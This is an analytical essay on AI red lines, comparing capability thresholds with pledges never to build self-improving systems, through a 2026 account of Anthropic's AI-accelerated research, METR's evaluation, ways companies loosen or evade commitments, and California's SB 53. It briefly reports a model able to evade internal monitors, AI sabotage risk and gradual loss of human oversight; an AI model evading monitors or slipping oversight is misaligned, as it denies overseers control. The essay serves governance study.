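The main objection is that nobody knows how to do this for a large language model. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet. A mathematical proof would need an exact definition of something like deception and a way to derive guarantees from billions of numbers that no one fully understands.

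Russell accepts that no one can currently show that a large language model complies with even a short list of red lines. He would keep the requirement anyway, because regulators do not excuse a drug company or a nuclear plant when proof is difficult. At the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, he said companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe".

Taken literally, Russell's rule would keep today's models off the market, in effect imposing a design refusal on the whole industry. The comparison with nuclear power also supports a milder rule, because nuclear regulators accept engineering estimates that an accident is very unlikely, without requiring proof that it is impossible. Regulators could ask for similar estimates for AI, but these would depend partly on tests with the weaknesses described above.

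Russell is right that developers should carry the burden of proof, because they hold most of the evidence about whether either kind of red line has been crossed. How much they can prove depends on what the red line covers. No developer can yet prove that a capable model will never copy itself. But a developer could use access controls and complete activity logs to show a regulator that no AI system had started a training run without a named employee's approval.

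## Recursive self-improvement in 2026: both forms applied to one case

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This makes recursive self-improvement a good case for comparing the two forms of red line, because enough is known about the underlying research to ask how a pledge never to build self-improving systems would have affected Anthropic and its rivals.

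### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, up from the 80% that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June. This figure doesn't show who had the idea for the code, and it counts code that changes how a model learns the same as any other code.

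The second figure is closer to what a red line on self-improvement is about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" still means that Claude worked under human supervision. The estimate's obvious weakness is that Claude models rated work by Claude models. If they applied a looser standard for "led" over time, the figure would rise without any change in the research. That could explain some of the increase, but probably not most of such a large rise in six months.

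Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

None of this shows how much faster the research is going. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate this from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every economic model Kwa tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is generous, since AI-written code may well be wordier.

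### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked at the speed of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

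On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish came mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
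|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes mostly from changing an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. On the published evidence alone, the acceleration could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. METR's team used other evidence to settle on a figure near two, and not all of its members agreed.

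Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. Unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. An outsider who waits for product launches would therefore learn of an acceleration late or mistake it for a one-time jump.

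METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Better training methods are another possible factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

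Press coverage dropped some of these qualifications. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR was unsure how far it applied to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

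### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

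The reason is plausible, and it creates a lasting problem for thresholds of this kind. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research is a detailed account of how it does so, which is also what a competitor would most like to read. METR could say where a redaction had affected its conclusions, but readers still have to trust its judgement, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

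Two other facts about the process are relevant to that trust. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### How "less than two" became "met"

METR had been criticising Anthropic's treatment of this danger since the spring. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

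The August risk report led to a sharper dispute. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

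METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and said "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". This is a fair criticism. Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so the public wording implied a margin that Anthropic's own numbers did not support. METR did not say that Anthropic had definitely crossed the line, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not by 15 July, the date the report covered.

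Anthropic then revised its position in three successive versions of its securities filing, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared:

- On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened in the past, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

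METR's assessment came out between the second and third versions. That timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped, but Anthropic said it based its judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had shown.

The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents do not contradict each other. One concerns a single model and the other the pace of progress across models, and the policy lets the company meet the threshold by either route. On the second route, the one Anthropic used, three things have to be true:

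1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the baseline rate of progress. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with its fastest extended progress without such help.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

METR's evidence fits the second and third conditions fairly well. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The first condition is harder to assess because METR compared recent progress with an earlier period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period. If Anthropic's best earlier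 run was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate holds against the stricter baseline, but that estimate is uncertain enough that an equally informed reader could place Anthropic just below the threshold.

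The word "expect" let Anthropic act without settling this. That is useful because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### What a doubling implies

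Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress in AI capabilities. Cotra argues that reaching it requires AI to make researchers much more than twice as fast.

Progress in capabilities comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit per year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of progress to begin with, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up AI has caused, so Cotra uses a range of two to three.

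Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a standard economic model where output grows with the square root of each:

algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

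The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have used up the easy improvements sooner, so they need still more help to keep going. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the agreement may be a coincidence. Cotra's figure changes a great deal if her model gives less weight to labour or more to computing power.

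### What the declaration changed

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets out planned work for this threshold, rather than an automatic halt. The main item is what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal safeguard testing that finds more jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It is to report on this work, subject to outside review.

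As of 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. It had already promised in September to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, so the declaration did not prompt that promise.

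The biggest change came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. The declaration 20 days earlier may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. The pause also leaves the company free to use new models in its own research, where recursive self-improvement happens.

Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead of its rivals is more relevant, since it also applies when Anthropic will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. A company that meets the threshold by expecting future models to speed up its research should at least ask whether that promise applies. The answer depends on what Google DeepMind and OpenAI are doing, and their public statements are not enough to determine it.

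But commercial pressure favors pursuing recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October filing as putting recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", at the core of its business plan. In his view, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

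In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

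Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. In the interview, the term had the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors.

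The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep a steady pace. AI could supply that extra effort, making it a major cause of the gains without making them come any faster. In that case, AI could do most of Google DeepMind's research without the company crossing its threshold, which depends on progress speeding up substantially. Alternatively, the October report may have been out of date by late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

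OpenAI's position is clearer under its own framework, where GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High for self-improvement but not Critical. Two months before that finding, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, decide which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

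OpenAI is also hard to compare with Anthropic because its numerical test for Critical is a fivefold acceleration, and a speed-up like Anthropic's would fall well short of that.

### Would a pledge have been broken?

A pledge never to build a self-improving system could forbid any AI that does a substantial part of the work of developing its successors, even under human supervision, or only one that runs the process without human direction. The second, looser reading is closer to what Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI seems to mean, and to the word "autonomous" in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

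| Company | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | broken, probably between February and August 2026 | kept so far |
| OpenAI | broken by the automated research intern, if not earlier | kept so far |
| Google DeepMind | probably broken, on its chief's account | kept so far |
| Microsoft AI | depends on how far its own self-improvement research has gone | depends on who controls its training runs |

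The strict verdict is hard to avoid for Anthropic, since a quarter of research and development is a substantial part by most standards. Any exact date would be arbitrary, because Claude's share grew gradually and the pledge would have set no percentage. Google DeepMind could contest the verdict by arguing that code is the engineers' own work when they steer it, and that the AI is only a tool.

On the loose reading, all three companies could say with good reason that they had kept the pledge. Claude works under supervision, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to replacing its researchers. OpenAI's people still make the important decisions, and Google's engineers contribute to most code changes. But Anthropic warned in its filing that, as Claude takes on more of the work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes" until people find them difficult to understand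 and control. This gradual loss of oversight could break the pledge even on the loose reading.

Microsoft AI has put the most emphasis on refusing to build such systems, and it is the hardest of the four to judge. Suleyman said in 2025 that it was pursuing recursive self-improvement, so a strict pledge would rule out part of its stated research programme. To apply the loose reading, an outsider would need to know how much of its research is led by models and whether a person approves each training run. METR's work at Anthropic shows how an evaluator might investigate this. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but not Microsoft.

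Anthropic's threshold gave the company a reason to collect data on the speed of its research and gave METR a standard to hold it to. When Anthropic published "less than two", METR could respond with a figure of 1.97. A loose pledge would probably have produced none of this, because everyone could agree that people were still in charge, and no number would have shown otherwise. Anthropic does publish a measure of how well people can oversee and intervene in what its AI agents do, and a company with a loose pledge would need a similar measure to show that it was keeping the pledge.

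A strict pledge could have produced a finding much sooner. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it intended to build an automated research intern. If it had been under such a pledge, critics could have objected that day, a year before the system existed and without testing anything. But their objection would have depended on OpenAI being open about its plans, and a company under that pledge would have had good reason to describe the same project as a coding assistant.

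However, people who think self-improving AI is too dangerous to build would have reason to prefer the strict pledge, which, if kept honestly, would have stopped Anthropic's research from reaching this stage. The threshold allowed Claude's share of the work to rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, and about ten weeks later the company declared that it had met the threshold.

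## How each kind of commitment is weakened or got round

A developer can weaken a red line openly by changing its text, or get round it without changing the text. Most of the documented changes come from Anthropic, but that is partly because it keeps a public log of its revisions, so it doesn't show that other companies have kept their commitments better.

### Open changes to thresholds

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security half of that standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to stop. A new footnote excluded every "sophisticated" insider. It counts employees as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary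 access.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It said that amateurs would sooner jailbreak a model than steal one, that few employees could carry out a theft, and that the main danger from AI that automates research was sabotage by the AI itself.

Critics answered that the exclusion might cover much of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not explained which systems process weights. They added that criminal hackers, whom ASL-3 still has to keep out, often take over an employee's account. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers but weaker for automated research, because a less careful developer could steal a model that can automate research and use it to speed up its own work.

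The timing made some critics suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. Nobody has shown this, and the company might have met it for a few days with costly temporary measures. But Anthropic said that when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had anticipated that it might need ASL-3. It could have revised the standard then, instead of a week before the standard applied.

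Another change, in March 2025, was harder to notice. Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its stated reason, in the policy document's changelog, was that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. Its public web page mentioned a new promise to reconsider its thresholds regularly, but not the dropped one.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

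| Situation | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security is not ready for a new model | "we will pause training" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | the strictest measures become recommendations to the whole industry |
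| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | no threshold at this level |
| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | at least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | security research and other projects, with protection against states only recommended |

Anthropic's old promise to pause always had exceptions. GovAI traced the escape clause in the second row back to the "extreme emergency" exception of 2023, which Anthropic widened in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic removed the promise to pause 16 months after widening the exception.

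Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a trial with real laboratory work, but such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

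Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. According to Semafor, a board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", although many readers thought the policy was meant to bind the company in that way.

The rewrite also came two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic then replaced that threshold with a higher one, and seems to have done so because a model had got close to it. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the old threshold would have required.

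GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but later favoured it on balance. They thought an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it would not keep. They also pointed out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger a pause. Their main worry was that Anthropic would now find it easier to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused an outcry, but publishing a report that acknowledged the risk and defending the release probably would not.

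That worry seems right. A promise to pause works because a company that openly breaks it loses trust, and a company that rewrites the promise before it has to pause avoids most of that loss. Anthropic lost some trust, but it never had to release a model in open breach of its policy.

In the April 2025 update to its policy, OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would do so only if it first confirmed rigorously that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

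Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision in the same update to make testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The conditions are weaker than they look because OpenAI itself judges whether each is met, and it is easy to be more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards. The promise of a public announcement is more useful, since it would let outsiders challenge the decision. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using the clause.

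### Open changes to refusals

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it had pledged since 2018 not to pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. The list was short and public, so anyone could see what had been removed. The new principles instead promised human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, defended the update by arguing that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning its own red lines.

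Microsoft AI's code of conduct is still a draft, so the company can delete a passage without breaking a promise. When it publishes the revised version, the passages to compare are the few that restrict the company itself, especially the one against engineering models to escape human control.

How firmly the finished code binds Microsoft will depend on who can amend it and how soon the public learns of changes. Under Microsoft's existing procedure for its threshold framework, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews each change before adoption, and the company publishes material revisions within 30 days. Microsoft could in principle adopt a looser rule, release a model under it, and announce the new rule a few weeks later. Anthropic publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect. If Microsoft used its framework procedure for the code of conduct, it could also loosen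 the code's refusals before telling the public.

### Ways round a refusal

The easiest way to get round a refusal is to rename the property it rules out. A laboratory that has promised not to build self-improving AI could describe a project as "continual learning" or "automated experimentation". Suleyman defines his own red line partly through the name "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that always works in the service of people. He openly explains the term, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft AI has renamed a project to get past its pledge. But nearly every developer says its systems serve people, so the name alone would exclude very little.

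A developer can also build a system with the prohibited property in small steps. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew gradually during 2026, and a company under a pledge could have defended each month's increase as a modest extension of the last. Anthropic had made no such pledge, and there is no documented case of a company getting round a pledge this way. One remedy is to compare each new system with those that existed when the company made the pledge, since the total change is much harder to call modest.

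There is no documented case of a developer assembling a forbidden system from permitted parts, though combining parts in this way is ordinary engineering. Microsoft AI built its diagnostic system this way, with nothing evasive about it. A laboratory could combine a model that proposes experiments, another that writes the code and a scheduler that starts the training runs. Each part might pass a review of individual models only, even if the combined system were forbidden.

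A subtler way around a refusal is to call the work research. Many companies apply stricter rules to products than to experiments, which makes sense for most products. But a refusal to pursue self-improvement would mean almost nothing if it exempted research, because the danger begins in the laboratory. Suleyman's remark that Microsoft AI is pursuing recursive self-improvement could be read as relying on such an exemption, but he has not claimed one, so it is not a documented evasion.

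#### Selling what one will not build

Microsoft AI's pledges do not appear to cover the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft sells through its cloud service and uses in its Copilot products. Suleyman's essay is about what his own team would build, and the code of conduct applies to MAI models.

Microsoft's threshold framework does not fill the gap. It covers Microsoft's own frontier models, but covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Models that Microsoft only hosts or lightly adapts seem to fall outside the framework. The company's broader AI governance programme applies to every model it deploys, but that programme is a process for managing risk and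 contains no refusal of the kind Suleyman describes.

Microsoft could therefore sell GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates High for self-improvement, without breaking any of Microsoft AI's pledges. Microsoft hasn't hidden this, since the pledges are about building systems and most readers would read them that way. Refusing to sell the model also wouldn't stop OpenAI from making it. Still, a company that considers a kind of system too dangerous to build should explain why such a system is safe to distribute.

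Internal use of models bought from other companies is a harder problem, because Microsoft AI's researchers could have one write the training code for the next MAI model. No MAI system would be improving itself, so the company could say it had kept its pledge even if AI did most of the work. There is no public evidence that this has happened on a large scale. A pledge could rule this out by covering any AI system that develops another, whoever made it.

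### Ways round a threshold

In an October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic admitted to late and weak testing. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the deadline, and some of them lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting a model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. The evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

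The company judged that all of this posed minimal risk, and none of it looks deliberate. Its response matters more than the three-day delay, because it loosened the requirement it had missed by lengthening the interval between evaluations. It gave the sensible reason that rushing makes evaluations worse.

The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI argued that frequent releases require automated evaluations, with occasional deeper checks. To tell whether the shorter reviews were more efficient or just weaker, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had stopped doing.

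A developer could instead choose tests so narrow that a dangerous model stays below the threshold. Since October 2024, Anthropic has not fixed its tests in advance, because predefined tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms. This lets it use better tests as they appear, but also lets staff choose tests after seeing what the model can do. There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately picked tests to make its safety record look better. The closest is another case Anthropic disclosed in 2024, in which it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy without amending the policy. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment, and Anthropic said the new tasks were a stronger test.

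#### Keeping the model inside the company

A policy that applies mainly at release does not fully cover the months before it, when a model may already be helping to build its successor. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High for self-improvement needs stronger security, but only a Critical rating requires a halt to development. OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers models released to outsiders, but it covers models used only inside the company just "in some cases", when the risk is that a model might get round oversight.

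Anthropic covers more, because its risk reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones, and at a minimum any that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". But a model that did most of the research while a person approved each stage might not meet that description. Anthropic also has 30 days after deciding that an internal model qualifies before it must publish anything about it.

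There is no documented case of a developer holding a model back to avoid a threshold. However, the policies as written let a company use these routes without breaking a rule.

#### Deciding that the safeguards are good enough

In the final step of a threshold procedure, executives who have an interest in releasing the model decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, which leaves a lot of room for convenient judgement. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic deliberately did not specify how many hours testers should spend attacking the safeguards or what result would count as a pass.

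That policy also let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that could be put in place faster if the full safeguards were not ready. These measures had to give the same level of assurance, and Anthropic expected to rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights. In practice, this replaced the firm requirement to stop with a requirement to find substitute safeguards.

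*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that OpenAI commits to so little about the level of assurance its safeguards must provide that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection to the wording is fair, but it does not show that OpenAI has misrepresented poor safeguards as good ones. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors, and it disclosed this weakness when it released the model. The closest thing to a specific allegation of misrepresentation is the suspicion about Anthropic's security in May 2025, and in that case Anthropic changed the standard instead of misreporting whether it had met it.

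### Which moves outsiders can see

| Move | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Changing a published policy | the old and new wording, if someone has kept both |
| Using OpenAI's adjustment clause | OpenAI's announcement, if it keeps its promise to make one |
| Selling another developer's model | the product catalogue |
| Accepting weak safeguards | successful attacks after release |
| Testing late | nothing, unless the company publishes the dates |
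| Testing weakly or narrowly | abilities that other people find after release |
| Keeping a model inside the company | very little without access to internal records |
| Renaming the property, or calling it research | public descriptions that don't match what staff say |
| Small steps, or permitted parts | almost nothing without internal records |

Evading a capability threshold tends to leave more evidence than evading a pledge never to build a system, because outsiders can test a released model but not a research project.

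This advantage disappears when the model never leaves the company. A developer that ran weak tests and kept the model for internal use could cross a threshold for automated research and leave no more public evidence than if it had broken a pledge never to build such a model. Internal use matters most for self-improvement, so crossed thresholds are much harder for outsiders to see in the area that both forms of red line cover.

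### The pressure from rivals

Anthropic and Google both cited competition to defend their changes, and Suleyman concedes that less careful developers may move faster. A simple game shows why competition affects both forms of red line. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep a promise that holds them back or go ahead. The numbers are illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

| | B keeps its promise | B goes ahead |
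|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, have each made a promise. If B keeps its promise, A gets a payoff of 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking its promise in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The incentives are the same whether the developers promised never to build a certain design or to wait for safeguards.

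Now suppose A promises to hold back only as long as B does. If A can see what B is doing and respond in time, B gets 3 for keeping its promise and 1 for starting a race, so it does better by keeping it. A does not need to be certain of catching B. If A notices a breach with probability *d*, B can expect 1 × *d* + 4 × (1 − *d*), or 4 − 3*d*, from going ahead, which is less than 3 whenever *d* is above one third.

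A company's promise to hold back is more stable if it is conditional on a rival doing the same. The condition gives the rival a reason to cooperate, and the company never has to hold back alone, which is when its investors and staff would press hardest for it to give up.

A conditional promise by developer A is also less protective, because developer B may go ahead regardless. Suppose B does, and each developer that goes ahead brings an independent 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 10% if A has promised unconditionally and keeps its word, but 19% if A's promise is conditional, because A then goes ahead too.

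Anthropic would object that a careful developer that stays in the race makes the others safer through its research and its influence on policy. In this example, A's presence would have to cut each developer's risk from 10% to about 5% just to bring the total risk down to what it would be without A. That is possible, but it is a large effect to assume, and a company that wants to stay in the race has a motive to assume it.

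Much also depends on what a developer does when it is unsure about its rivals. GovAI noted that the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy reversed the company's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals were careless. It now begins with looser commitments and tightens them if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. If two developers followed the new rule and could not check on each other, both would go ahead, even if each would have stopped had it known the other was willing to stop.

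Anthropic's condition is hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model. If there were four such competitors, all careful, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining convincing evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Anthropic warns that in many cases "we will not have enough information". OpenAI's adjustment clause has the safer default because OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has confirmed that a rival is taking the risk.

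Conditional refusals would be harder to sustain than conditional thresholds, because a developer can learn something about a rival's safeguards by attacking its public models but can't use those models to find out what the rival has decided not to build. With the payoffs above, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough to keep both developers to their promises. The chance of detecting a secret project to automate AI research may be lower than that unless outsiders can inspect the laboratory.

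## Who can enforce each kind of commitment

Before 2026, a developer that crossed its own red line risked little more than bad publicity. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to penalise the largest developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and since 2 August the European Commission has been able to fine them for managing serious risks badly. Both powers are well suited to enforcing capability thresholds, because developers write their thresholds into the documents that California and EU law require. A pledge never to build a certain system usually appears in an essay or an interview instead, so an enforcer needs another way to hold the developer to it.

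### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.

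California requires a company to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary threshold into a legal obligation. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. But the state doesn't choose the thresholds, and a company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

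This duty doesn't cover a refusal that a company has left out of its framework. Microsoft's framework, revised in February 2026 partly to match SB 53, contains the company's promise to pause but none of Mustafa Suleyman's refusals. The attorney general could therefore probably sue Microsoft for breaking that promise, but not for building the "unbounded" system that Suleyman ruled out.

SB 53 also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and the text doesn't limit this to statements in frameworks. If a company publicly said it wouldn't build self-improving AI while secretly building it, that statement might well count. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious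 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

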